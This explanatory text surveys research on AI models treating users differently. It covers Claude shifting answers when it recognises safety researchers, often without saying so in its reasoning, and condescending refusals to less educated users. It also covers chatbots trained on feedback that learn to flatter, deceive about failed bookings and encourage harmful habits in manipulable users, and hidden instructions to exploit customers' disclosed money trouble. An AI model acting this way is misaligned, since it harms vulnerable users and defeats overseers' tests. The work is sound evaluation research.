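1. Choose an action in an ethical dilemma, then state how likely it is that Claude would really act that way. In one dilemma, a starving person asks for a food voucher reserved for others.
2. Estimate the chance of solving a very hard exam question, without trying to solve it.
3. Grade a chatbot's answer from 1 to 10.
4. Respond to a request that could be harmful, such as how to create a convincing hoax "for educational purposes".

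For each identity, the study used the same 100 or so items per task and collected one response per item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading and Claude Sonnet 5 did the other tasks. The table gives the average shift for the prominent AI figures relative to ordinary users. The last column is the standard deviation among ordinary users, calculated from the study's estimates of random noise and of real variation between people.

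| Output | Average shift | Spread among ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in its own behaviour | −1.4 points | 0.63 |
| Estimated chance of solving the problem | −1.5 points | 1.25 |
| Grade out of 10 | −0.11 | 0.065 |

Confidence and estimated chances are in percentage points. The shifts are small, but they are highly significant (*p* < 0.001) because each is an average over 70 people. A shift of this size for one person could easily be random variation, particularly in estimated ability, where it is only 1.2 standard deviations.

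Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points, or nearly eight standard deviations (5.0 / 0.63 = 7.9). About 14 of the 280 identities would fall outside the middle 95 percent of the baseline by chance, but none would be expected near eight standard deviations. Safety researchers made up 23 of the identities and had eight of the ten largest overall effects. Zhong and colleagues found no evidence that any of these people had sought special treatment, and think the behaviour is an unintended result of training.

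Unknown people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so both the employer and the recognised name seem to matter. In a version of the test with reasoning switched off, celebrities outside AI raised Claude's confidence by only 0.24 points, so fame alone doesn't explain the result.

The study is better evidence that such effects exist than of how common they are, because the researchers ran a small pilot, then expanded only the tasks that showed an effect, using Claude models with some of the largest effects. The tasks they dropped tended to have more clear-cut answers. In one, Claude judged whether a model in a transcript had gamed its scoring, which is known as reward hacking.

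Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with four invented users, two of them at Anthropic, on 24 models from six families. This time a system prompt stated who the user was, and each model received 200 items per task. Relative to the invented users with ordinary Gmail addresses, Askell's identity had these effects:

| Output | Models with a lower result | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|
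| Confidence in its own behaviour | 22 of 24 | 16 |
| Grade for a quoted answer | 21 of 24 | 13 |
| Grade for an answer presented as the model's own | 22 of 24 | 12 |

No model had a significant shift in the opposite direction. The effects did not consistently grow or shrink in newer versions.

When the test was repeated with all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, the average shifts in confidence and grades were similar. Eight of the ten identities with the largest effects were again safety researchers, but Eliezer Yudkowsky ranked first and Askell only 45th. Testing a new model with one well-known name could therefore miss larger effects from others.

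### How rarely the reasoning mentions the user

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. An assessor could detect the effect of the user's identity by reading this reasoning if the model mentioned the user whenever that identity affected the answer. Zhong and colleagues had another language model search the reasoning in 14,066 trials from the main experiment. It found mentions of who the user was in 0.84 percent of trials and of the possibility of being tested in 1.5 percent.

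In the comparison of 24 models, explicit mentions of the user became much rarer over time. They appeared in 64 percent of GLM-4.6's reasoning and 30 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's, but in under 3 percent for the latest GPT and Claude models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63 percent. Companies often release only a summary of a closed model's reasoning, which could leave them out. But mentions also became less common in the GLM and DeepSeek models, whose weights are public, so summaries are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

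The researchers switched reasoning off to test whether the effect depends on it. Without reasoning, the prominent AI figures still produced 80 to 83 percent of the original shift in Claude's confidence. When the researchers instead gave the user an ordinary name and stated that the person tested Claude for misaligned behaviour, Claude mentioned the user far more often in its reasoning, and switching reasoning off shrank the shift from −3.82 to −1.70 points. Reading the reasoning may therefore reveal the influence of a stated job but miss that of a recognised name.

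### Worse answers for less advantaged users

The same method can test whether a chatbot gives some people worse help. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies before 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, then tested three models that are now old. In one experiment, each pair of biographies described users from the same country with the same hobbies and similar language, but different levels of education. The table shows the percentage of science questions answered correctly.

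| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy was 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the more educated one. For the two Americans, the difference was only 2.4 points. Llama did much worse with every biography than with none, but worse for the more educated American than for the less educated one. Someone who compared only the less educated American with no biography would wrongly conclude that less education lowered Llama's accuracy.

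Each row is based on a single biography, and the results depend on its wording. In another experiment, Claude answered about 80 percent of the science questions correctly for less educated Iranians, 10 points more than in the table. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results.

Part of the lost accuracy came from refusals. Across the experiments, Claude refused 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent of questions asked without a biography. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74 percent of those to less educated users, compared with under 1 percent of those to highly educated users. Claude told a Russian villager that a question about ovulation was unrelated to his interests in fishing, cars and folk music.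 Its use of the biography was not tacit here, because it stated its reason, which had more to do with his hobbies than his schooling.

Akpinar and colleagues found similar failures with randomly chosen users who had no connection to the question. In one example, a model wouldn't tell a Colombian swimmer who invented the hovercraft, because the question seemed unrelated to swimming. On biomedical questions, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 40.2 to 18.1 percent with randomly chosen users, but rose to 47.6 percent with users likely to ask those questions. The accuracy of the more advanced Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell less with randomly chosen users, from 53.2 to 44.1 percent.

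Comparing users who all have some connection to the question removes much of this problem. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 31.0 percent of the biomedical questions correctly for users with the lowest reading level and 40.8 percent for those with the highest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no gap, at 51.1 and 52.2 percent.

The most recent large test varied the user's English proficiency. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English of varying quality, then gave the same 5,000 translations to 34 open models. A one-point increase in one aspect of the English, on a four-point scale, was associated with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 points in response quality, on a five-point scale. By comparison, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with an increase of about 0.21 points.

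However, the task did not stay entirely the same. The scale for English included how well the request developed its ideas, and the instructions for the lowest level called for vague or off-topic content. Any reader would answer such a request less well, even without assuming anything about its author. When requests with similar meanings were compared, those with better grammar got slightly worse responses. The study is good evidence that people who write less clearly get worse help, but weak evidence that the models represent them unfavorably. The language model that scored the responses agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of 0.55), so the quality scores are also uncertain.

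### A reaction to a word or a model of a person

Even a well-controlled difference shows only that the output is sensitive to a cue, as with the spelling of "color" in the football question. A network might respond to "Iranian" because the word often appears near discussions of nuclear weapons, without modeling the person asking. Amanda Askell's name might make Claude more hesitant because it appears in texts about the uncertain character of AI systems.

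One way to investigate this is to signal the same attribute with a different cue. If a single representation of the user is responsible, different cues that activate it should have similar effects. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma 3 12B to complete sentences from Wikipedia. The model failed 7.5 percentage points more often when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White. When the instruction was instead in African American English, with no statement of race, the failure rate differed from that for standard English by only 0.6 points.

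Stating the user's race changed Gemma's behaviour, but using dialect hardly did. The word "Black" may have caused the change, or Gemma may not have inferred the user's race from the dialect. The dialect version was a single rewritten sentence, which may not have sounded like a real speaker. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were outright refusals. Most of the others were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt, so the introduction may have made the task unclear.

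Another way is to test whether one assumption about the user explains choices in several unrelated tasks, as with the exchange rate and the capital in the Eiffel Tower example.

### Inferring the user model from choices

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a method called UMPeek on this idea in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*. It targets assistants that store information about their users and consult it later. They use "user model" to mean this stored information, not an inference hidden in the network's activations. They present the method as a privacy attack because an outsider who deals with someone's assistant could use it to learn about that person.

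UMPeek looks for choices that the request left open. Suppose someone asks an assistant to find a restaurant without mentioning food preferences, and it suggests only vegetarian places. UMPeek hypothesizes that the user is vegetarian and repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs. Then it changes the task, such as to arranging catering. Vegetarian catering supports the hypothesis, while a menu full of meat contradicts it. UMPeek chooses each new request to settle whatever is still uncertain, and keeps only claims that have enough support and no contradictions.

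Li and colleagues scored the claims against what the assistants had stored, using F1, which is 1 when a method finds every stored fact and makes no false claims. UMPeek scored 0.619 across four collections of tasks and three memory systems, while the best of seven existing attacks scored 0.100. In a smaller comparison, UMPeek scored 0.651 when it adapted its requests, 0.281 when it made about the same number of requests in a fixed order, and 0.003 when it used only the first response. On three commercial memory services, it scored 0.500 with at most three requests, in tests limited to facts that the services had definitely stored.

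UMPeek does not compare the assistant's choices for one user with its choices for another. If an assistant suggested vegetarian food to everyone, the method could wrongly count this default as knowledge about one person. An assessor can check for this by sending the same requests to an assistant with no stored information, or with information about a different user.

### When the outputs do not differ

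A finding that a chatbot treats two users alike applies only to the outputs the assessor measured. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) gave GPT-4 and a LLaMA model 30 requests for career advice from each of eight identity groups. Neither model refused any request, but the average tone and the amount of hedging varied between groups. A test that counted only refusals would have missed this variation, though some of it may be due to chance, given the small number of requests.

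A group average can also hide opposite effects on individual members. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, prominent AI figures received about as many refusals as ordinary users. But Claude was suspicious of Askell's requests 7.3 percentage points less often than average, and of the linguist Emily Bender's 14 points more often.

The test may also be too imprecise to detect the effect. The study's estimates for refusals imply a standard deviation of about 3.2 points among ordinary users, so 95 percent of them would fall within about 6.3 points of the average. A person whose requests Claude refused five points more often than average would not have stood out. Testing each person on more items would reduce the part of this spread that comes from chance, but not the part that comes from real differences between ordinary users.

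The choice of identities also matters. Many safety evaluations use invented people and companies, which a model cannot recognise. If Zhong and colleagues had done the same, they could have found the effect of working at Anthropic, but not the much larger effect of Askell's name.

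## Training on simulated users, some of them easy to manipulate

A chatbot trained on its users' ratings can learn to treat users differently if they reward different behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot could learn to harm the users who are easiest to influence. They trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were gameable, meaning that a chatbot could get positive feedback from them by harmful means. They then compared how the trained chatbots treated gameable users and other users.

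### One round of training

The main chatbot was Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model whose developer had already trained it to be safe. Each round of further training had four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users. Every conversation starts from a different situation, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in advance. Most runs used 160 situations per environment in each round.
2. A second language model, usually another copy of Llama 3 8B, takes the user's perspective and rates each reply from 1 to 10. The score is the average rating Σ *k* *p*(*k*), where *p*(*k*) is the probability that the model gives to rating *k*.
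3. The highest-scoring sixteenth of the conversations count as "thumbs up" and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as "thumbs down". With 160 conversations, that makes ten of each.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization adjusts the chatbot so that replies like those in the first group become more likely and replies like those in the second become less likely.

The adjusted chatbot then starts the next round. The researchers continued until the ratings stopped rising, and tested the version with the highest ratings.

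This procedure gives the chatbot no examples of manipulation, so harmful behaviour can spread only if the chatbot happens to write a slightly more harmful reply and the simulated user rates that reply higher than the alternatives.

### Four settings

| Setting | Situation | What earns high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user is tempted by a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Approval, if the user is gameable | To encourage the habit |
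| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see this | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on actions | The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | The user taking the risk, because they then enjoy it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals their political views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

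In the first experiments, all the simulated users were easy to manipulate. Before training, Llama behaved well in nearly all conversations, though it behaved badly in some about risky actions and tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. Harmful behaviour also increased in three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

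Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always fails, and every simulated user who takes a risk enjoys it. They meant the experiments to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would.

Lying about a booking works on every user, because users can't see the error message, and the chatbot was even told this in its instructions. The researchers used the therapy setting to test whether a chatbot would single out particular users.

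### How gameable users differed from the others

Every user in the therapy setting came with notes, supposedly from earlier conversations, that listed their age, occupation, history and character traits. For gameable users, Claude wrote traits implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. One such user "tends to follow suggestions without questioning". For the others, it wrote traits implying that they were independent and made their own decisions.

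The two groups also gave different feedback. On overspending, the rating model's instructions said that a gameable user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, while any other user wanted it to advise against overspending.

The template for the user's opening message included an instruction for Claude to imply this preference. One gameable gambler writes that she just needs someone to tell her the risk is okay, while a nurse in the other group asks for help breaking her lottery habit. The chatbot could therefore use the notes, the message or both to tell the groups apart.

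### Harm to a 2 percent minority

Even when only 2 percent of users were easy to manipulate, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving appropriately toward the vast majority. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of easily manipulated users fell.

To compare how the two groups were treated, the researchers tested a chatbot trained with 10 percent gameable users on two versions of the same restaurant owner that differ only in character traits. In both, he has been off methamphetamine for three days, can hardly stay awake at work and asks whether to take a small dose. The chatbot told the dependent version that he needed the drug to keep his job, but it warned the other against it and suggested exercise or meditation.

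In this comparison, the researchers had the chatbot reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying. It usually justified harmful advice as for the user's own good. It noted that one user was "highly influenced by my opinions" and planned to exploit this, but did not mention the plan in its reply to her. These notes are weak evidence of how the chatbot ordinarily chooses its replies, because it had not used a scratchpad during training and the researchers repeatedly pressed it in their prompt to explain its motives.

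The researchers' harm scoring may have exaggerated the difference between the groups. For milder habits such as overeating, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, counted encouragement as harmful only if it also identified the user as gullible. The same encouraging reply could therefore count as harmful for a gameable user but not for anyone else. An assessor can avoid this by hiding the user's traits from the judge, or by asking it whether the reply encourages the habit instead of whether it is harmful. This scoring problem cannot explain the restaurant owner's case, where the two replies gave opposite advice.

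### Standard tests, safety training and filtering

Williams and colleagues also ran the trained chatbots on three public tests:

- 1,070 quiz questions, asked with and without a hint about which answer the user believed
- 210 arguments, poems and mathematical solutions to comment on, some of which the user claimed to like or to have written
- 400 unfinished sentences to complete, which test for toxic language

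The first two measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Training often had little effect on the scores, even when every user was gameable. When only 2 percent were, the chatbot scored the same as before training.

The quiz questions include no notes about a gullible user, so they lack the cue that sets off the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An assessor could repeat the tests with the character traits added to each prompt, but would have to know or guess which traits matter.

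The researchers then tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing examples of safe and unsafe replies from public datasets into every round. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

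Another safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them. The filter often missed this, although it had access to the failed bookings and its instructions described hiding errors as deceptive.

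### Why an average over users can miss the harm

Let *s* be the share of gameable users, *h*₁ the rate of harmful replies to them, and *h*₂ the rate for everyone else. The average rate is

*s* *h*₁ + (1 − *s*) *h*₂.

Suppose 2 percent of users are easy to manipulate, and a chatbot gives a harmful reply to a random 2 percent of all users. Training then makes it give harmful replies to every easily manipulated user and nobody else.

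| | Gameable users | Other users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| After training | 100% | 0% | 2% |

The average is the same, although the chatbot now harms every gameable user. If the rate for other users had stayed at 2 percent, the average would have risen only to about 4 percent. User ratings would not reveal the problem either, because gameable users rate the harmful replies highly.

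Separate results for each group would show the change if the assessor knows which groups to compare and tests enough users in the smaller one. An assessor who doesn't know the groups can run two independent conversations with each simulated user and count how many users receive harmful replies in both. In this example, the expected number rises from 4 in 10,000 before training (0.02 × 0.02) to 200 in 10,000 afterwards.

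### What the targeting proves

The trained chatbot treats gameable users differently, but it may only be reacting to certain words, as Claude may have reacted to Amanda Askell's name, without representing anyone as vulnerable. The notes describe different users' gullibility in similar terms, so the chatbot could treat these users differently just by learning to respond to those terms with encouragement.

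Williams and colleagues tried four other ways of distinguishing the groups. In these experiments, half of the users were gameable.

| Difference between the groups | Result |
|---|---|
| Favourite colour in the notes: red for gameable users, blue for others | Chatbot learned to target faster than with notes about gullibility |
| No notes, but fairly clear differences in the opening message | Also faster |
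| No notes, and only subtle differences in the opening message | Chatbot struggled with one exchange but not with two |
| Identical openings, so only the later conversation differs | Harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with others |

The colour experiment is the best evidence that targeting does not require a concept of vulnerability. A lucky red armband is unrelated to how easy a person is to manipulate, yet the chatbot learned to treat it as a sign that harmful replies would succeed. The researchers suggest that describing users as gullible may slow this learning because it makes a safety-trained model more careful with them at first.

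The chatbot may have linked red directly to encouragement, or it may have learned that people who like red want approval. Both rules lead to the same replies, so the experiment doesn't reveal which one it learned.

The experiment with identical opening messages comes closest to showing that the chatbot can tell from a user's behavior whether they are easy to manipulate. However, a language model wrote the users' later messages, and that model was told what the user wanted. A gameable user may have asked for approval again, in which case the chatbot only had to respond to the request.

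This experiment also doesn't show that a chatbot could identify a 2 percent minority from behaviour alone. Suppose gameable users reward a harmful reply as much as other users reward a good one. A harmful reply then has a higher expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, any cue that is more common among them than among other users is enough. If only 2 percent are, the cue has to be more than 49 times as common among them, because the odds before seeing it are 1 to 49.

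Notes written specifically to mark gameable users can easily be that informative, but the conduct in the last experiment apparently was not. If the same rates of harmful conversations, 75 percent with gameable users and 20 percent with others, applied to a population with 2 percent gameable users, 93 percent of the harmful conversations would be with the other users. They would give those conversations low ratings, so further training would probably make the chatbot more cautious. Williams and colleagues also expect the rates to depend on the share of gameable users.

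### Variations that would distinguish a cue from a user model

An assessor can test whether the chatbot has learned more than a link to particular words by changing the cues after training. The table gives an invented example of each variation and the result each explanation predicts.

| Variation | Example | Link to particular words | General model of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | The notes say that the user signs whatever a salesman gives her | Targeting weakens or stops | Targeting continues |
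| Conflicting cues | The notes describe the user's brother as gullible, but the user as independent | Chatbot may target the user | Chatbot does not target the user |
| Conduct only | With no notes, the user gives in to a weak argument about which phone to buy, then mentions gambling | No targeting | Targeting begins after the user gives in |

Each variation needs a matched control. For the conduct test, the control could be a user who hears the same weak argument about the phone and rejects it.

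There is already some evidence about how the chatbot responds to new wording. It had not merely memorised individual users, since no starting situation appeared twice during training and the harmful behaviour carried over to habits that the researchers had left out. But Claude wrote all the notes from the same template, and they often describe gullibility in similar ways, for example as excessive trust in "the therapist's words".

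Passing the test of new wording would be only modest evidence of a user model, because simple classifiers can pass it too. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained text classifiers to recognise sales replies that exploit something a customer has disclosed. When customers expressed the same vulnerabilities in new words, the classifiers' AUC fell by only 6.2 points. Tests that involve conflicting cues and conduct over several turns are harder to pass by relying on particular words.

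The main experiment by Jiang and colleagues also provides a good model for matched controls. They did not train the chatbots they tested. Instead, they gave 15 existing models a hidden instruction to steer customers toward an option that the model would not otherwise have recommended. Each customer message came in two versions that differed by one sentence, such as whether money was extremely tight or not an issue. The researchers measured how often the reply used this disclosure to put pressure on the customer. They calculated

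(*V*₁ − *V*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀),

where *V* is the rate for vulnerable customers, *C* is the rate for the controls, and 1 and 0 mean with and without the hidden instruction. This removes any effect that the instruction has on both kinds of customer.

Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or money trouble. Across the nine open models, the effect was 10.4 percentage points for money trouble and 6.7 for distress. But customers who said they didn't understand the subject were exploited 3.4 points less than those who claimed to know it, and having nobody to talk to made no difference. The models were therefore not responding to vulnerability in general. Money trouble may give the model material for a sales argument, such as presenting the option as a saving.

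Knowing which rule produced the harmful advice helps predict who else is at risk and choose a remedy, even though it makes no difference to the user who received the advice. Deleting the stored notes would protect users if the chatbot relied on phrases in those notes, but not if it could recognise the same people from how they behave in conversation.

### Chatbots trained on real users' reactions

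On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

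OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

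As in the simulations, rewarding users' approval apparently contributed to harmful behaviour that routine tests missed. But OpenAI describes a general shift in behaviour and does not compare vulnerable users with others, so the episode is not evidence of targeting. OpenAI made several changes at once, so it is hard to say how much the ratings contributed. The company found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increases it broadly.

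Meta ran a more controlled experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji. They used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to a version trained without the heart reward or to one of two versions trained with it.

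| Weight of the heart reward | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one reply in 1,000 originally received a heart, so a 28 percent increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, and the most heavily trained version learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. This is a harmless version of the link between red and encouragement, because the chatbot learned a surface feature that went with approval.

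Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Some people who use a chatbot in these ways may be emotionally dependent on it, but Han and colleagues divided the results by use, not by type of user. The model that predicted hearts could take up to ten earlier turns of the conversation as input, so training could in principle have rewarded different replies for different people, but the published results do not show whether it did.

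Training on ratings is dangerous in this way only if some real users approve of replies that harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in conversations with Claude. They used language models to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgements or important personal decisions. In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the flagged ones received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was also true of conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were lower than average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that conflicted with their values, often because they expressed regret.

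These figures do not prove that the harmful content earned the approval, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a network that scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. The replies it picked were about as likely to be disempowering as those picked without it. Such a model may therefore not amplify the problem, as raw ratings could, but it doesn't correct it either.

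In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. This is less than the 2 percent in the simulations, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 of them daily, enough for a training process to learn from. But a person in crisis may well give the highest rating to an honest reply, so these users are not necessarily gameable. To find out whether training on real ratings leads to targeting, a company would have to compare its model's responses to vulnerable and other users before and after that training, ideally with a version trained without the ratings as a control.

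## Whether results from simulated users hold for real people

Gameable users are language models instructed what to approve of. A chatbot that learns to exploit them may not exploit real people, or it may harm people in ways that no simulated user would reveal. Results can fail to carry over because simulated users write and react differently from people, because they have only the weaknesses their designers thought of, or because the tested model detects the simulation and changes its behaviour.

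### People and simulators on the same tasks

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles flight bookings and shop orders for customers played by a language model. They had 451 people play the customers instead, with three conversations for each of 165 tasks, then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

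The researchers scored how closely each simulator resembled people on an index from 0 to 100, based on conversational style, the agent's success and ratings of the agent. Different groups of people scored 92.7 against one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Of GPT-4o's messages, 49 percent were polite and 1 percent were short, compared with 15 percent and 29 percent of people's messages. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once and rarely expressed anger. The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people but up to 77.8 percent with simulators.

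If every simulated user is polite and thorough, a test could miss a chatbot's tendency to treat terse, impatient or unsure users differently. The human participants were also playing a role, so real customers might differ from the simulated users even more than the participants did.

A simulator can come close to the average success rate with real users and still be far off on particular groups of tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of the retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the agent. They chose tasks so that the agent's success rates with a simulated customer, measured over five runs per task, were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. The average was therefore 50 percent with the simulator, compared with 45.2 percent with Americans. But the agent succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people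 on the tasks it had never completed with the simulator, and only 39 percent of the time on those it had completed in 60 percent of runs. Part of the difference on the hardest tasks is probably chance, since the agent can fail five times in a row on a task it is able to complete.

The choice of simulator also affected the result. The same agent's success rate across all 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 percent, depending on which of four models played the customer.

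### Models trained to imitate users

Most simulators are chatbots prompted to act as users, and their training as helpful assistants may be why they are so cooperative. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, on the users' side of about 344,000 real conversations from WildChat. Given a general goal, it writes the user's messages and decides when to stop. Its opening messages were about as varied in vocabulary as those of real users, and much more varied than GPT-4o's. In coding and maths conversations, GPT-4o's success rate as the assistant was 57.4 percent when UserLM-8b played the user and 74.6 percent when a prompted chatbot did.

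A simulated user can make a task harder without being more realistic, so a lower success rate is not necessarily more accurate. In the customer-service comparison, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the likeness index, below GPT-4o's 71.2, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The agent succeeded less often with all four specialised simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions.

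### What changes a simulated user's mind

A test for manipulation depends on how users respond to influence. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them and mark the replies that change their view. Eight language models played the person who wrote each post and judged two replies separately, one that had changed the person's view and one that had not. Across 3,016 such pairs, the models were right 54 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

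The models agreed with one another much more than with people, so getting the same result from several simulators may only reflect errors they share.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, recorded people's beliefs after every message from an AI persuader and compared them with those of several simulators. They also tried a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the proposition. On average, an ordinary prompted simulator's beliefs moved 7.6 points further on a 100-point scale after this repetition than after GPT-5's arguments. In one case, its belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet rose from 3 to 92 percent after repetition but did not change after GPT-5's arguments. A policy trained on such a simulated user could learn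 to rely on repetition and then fail to persuade real people.

Moore and colleagues built another simulator that keeps explicit probabilities for a set of related beliefs and updates them after each message. Repetition ranked last of six persuaders against this simulator, but second against the ordinary one. A language model rated the new simulator's conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real conversations and 65 for the ordinary simulator's. But in a small test of how well each simulator predicted particular people's beliefs, the average errors were almost identical, at 0.143 and 0.145. The new simulator is clearly less easily swayed, but the evidence that it predicts individuals better is weak.

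Language models have difficulty predicting how people's beliefs will change, even when they don't have to play the user. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, and in four of the six conditions it had a hidden incentive to steer them. Language models' predictions of how far each person's belief would shift correlated with the actual shifts at about 0.3 to 0.5. Scores from four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion did not track the size of the shifts. Counting manipulative phrases can therefore describe how a chatbot behaves but is a poor way to measure how much it changes users' beliefs.

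### Weaknesses that nobody wrote into the simulation

The notes about gameable users describe gullibility and dependence because the researchers had those weaknesses in mind. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) has a similar limit because its simulated users follow scenarios and objectives fixed in advance. Its developers chose the simulator from six candidates based on five experts' ratings of how realistic the conversations seemed. But a simulated user can seem realistic and still lack a weakness that many people have.

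*AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of delusion-related language, based its simulated users on individual people's past Reddit posts. The simulated users' concerns and style therefore come from real people, but a language model still generates their reactions to the chatbot.

A more thorough solution is to learn from people's choices and let an adversary search for the weaknesses. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this in three steps:

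1. People performed a task under ordinary conditions. The researchers trained a small recurrent network, the learner model, to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and the outcomes.
2. They froze the learner model and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary, a second network that steered the learner model's choices by controlling rewards or the order of events.
3. New participants performed the task with the adversary in control.

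| Task | People in the training data | People tested | Adversary's aim | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two squares | 484 | 157 | Make people prefer one square, with exactly 25 rewards assigned to each | They chose it 70% of the time |
| Press a key for a common shape but not for a rare one | 770 | 139 | Cause errors by timing the rare shape | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with random timing |
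| Invest money with a partner for ten rounds | 232 | 209 | Earn as much as possible as the partner | It earned more than with random repayments |
| The same investment game | 232 | 155 | Make both players' earnings equal | The gap was smaller than with random repayments |

All four effects were statistically significant. In simulations of the first task, the adversary first rewarded the target square until the learner model preferred it, then assigned the other square's rewards to moments when the model was unlikely to choose that square. In the investment game, the profit-seeking adversary made large repayments at first, then reduced them sharply and paid nothing in the last round.

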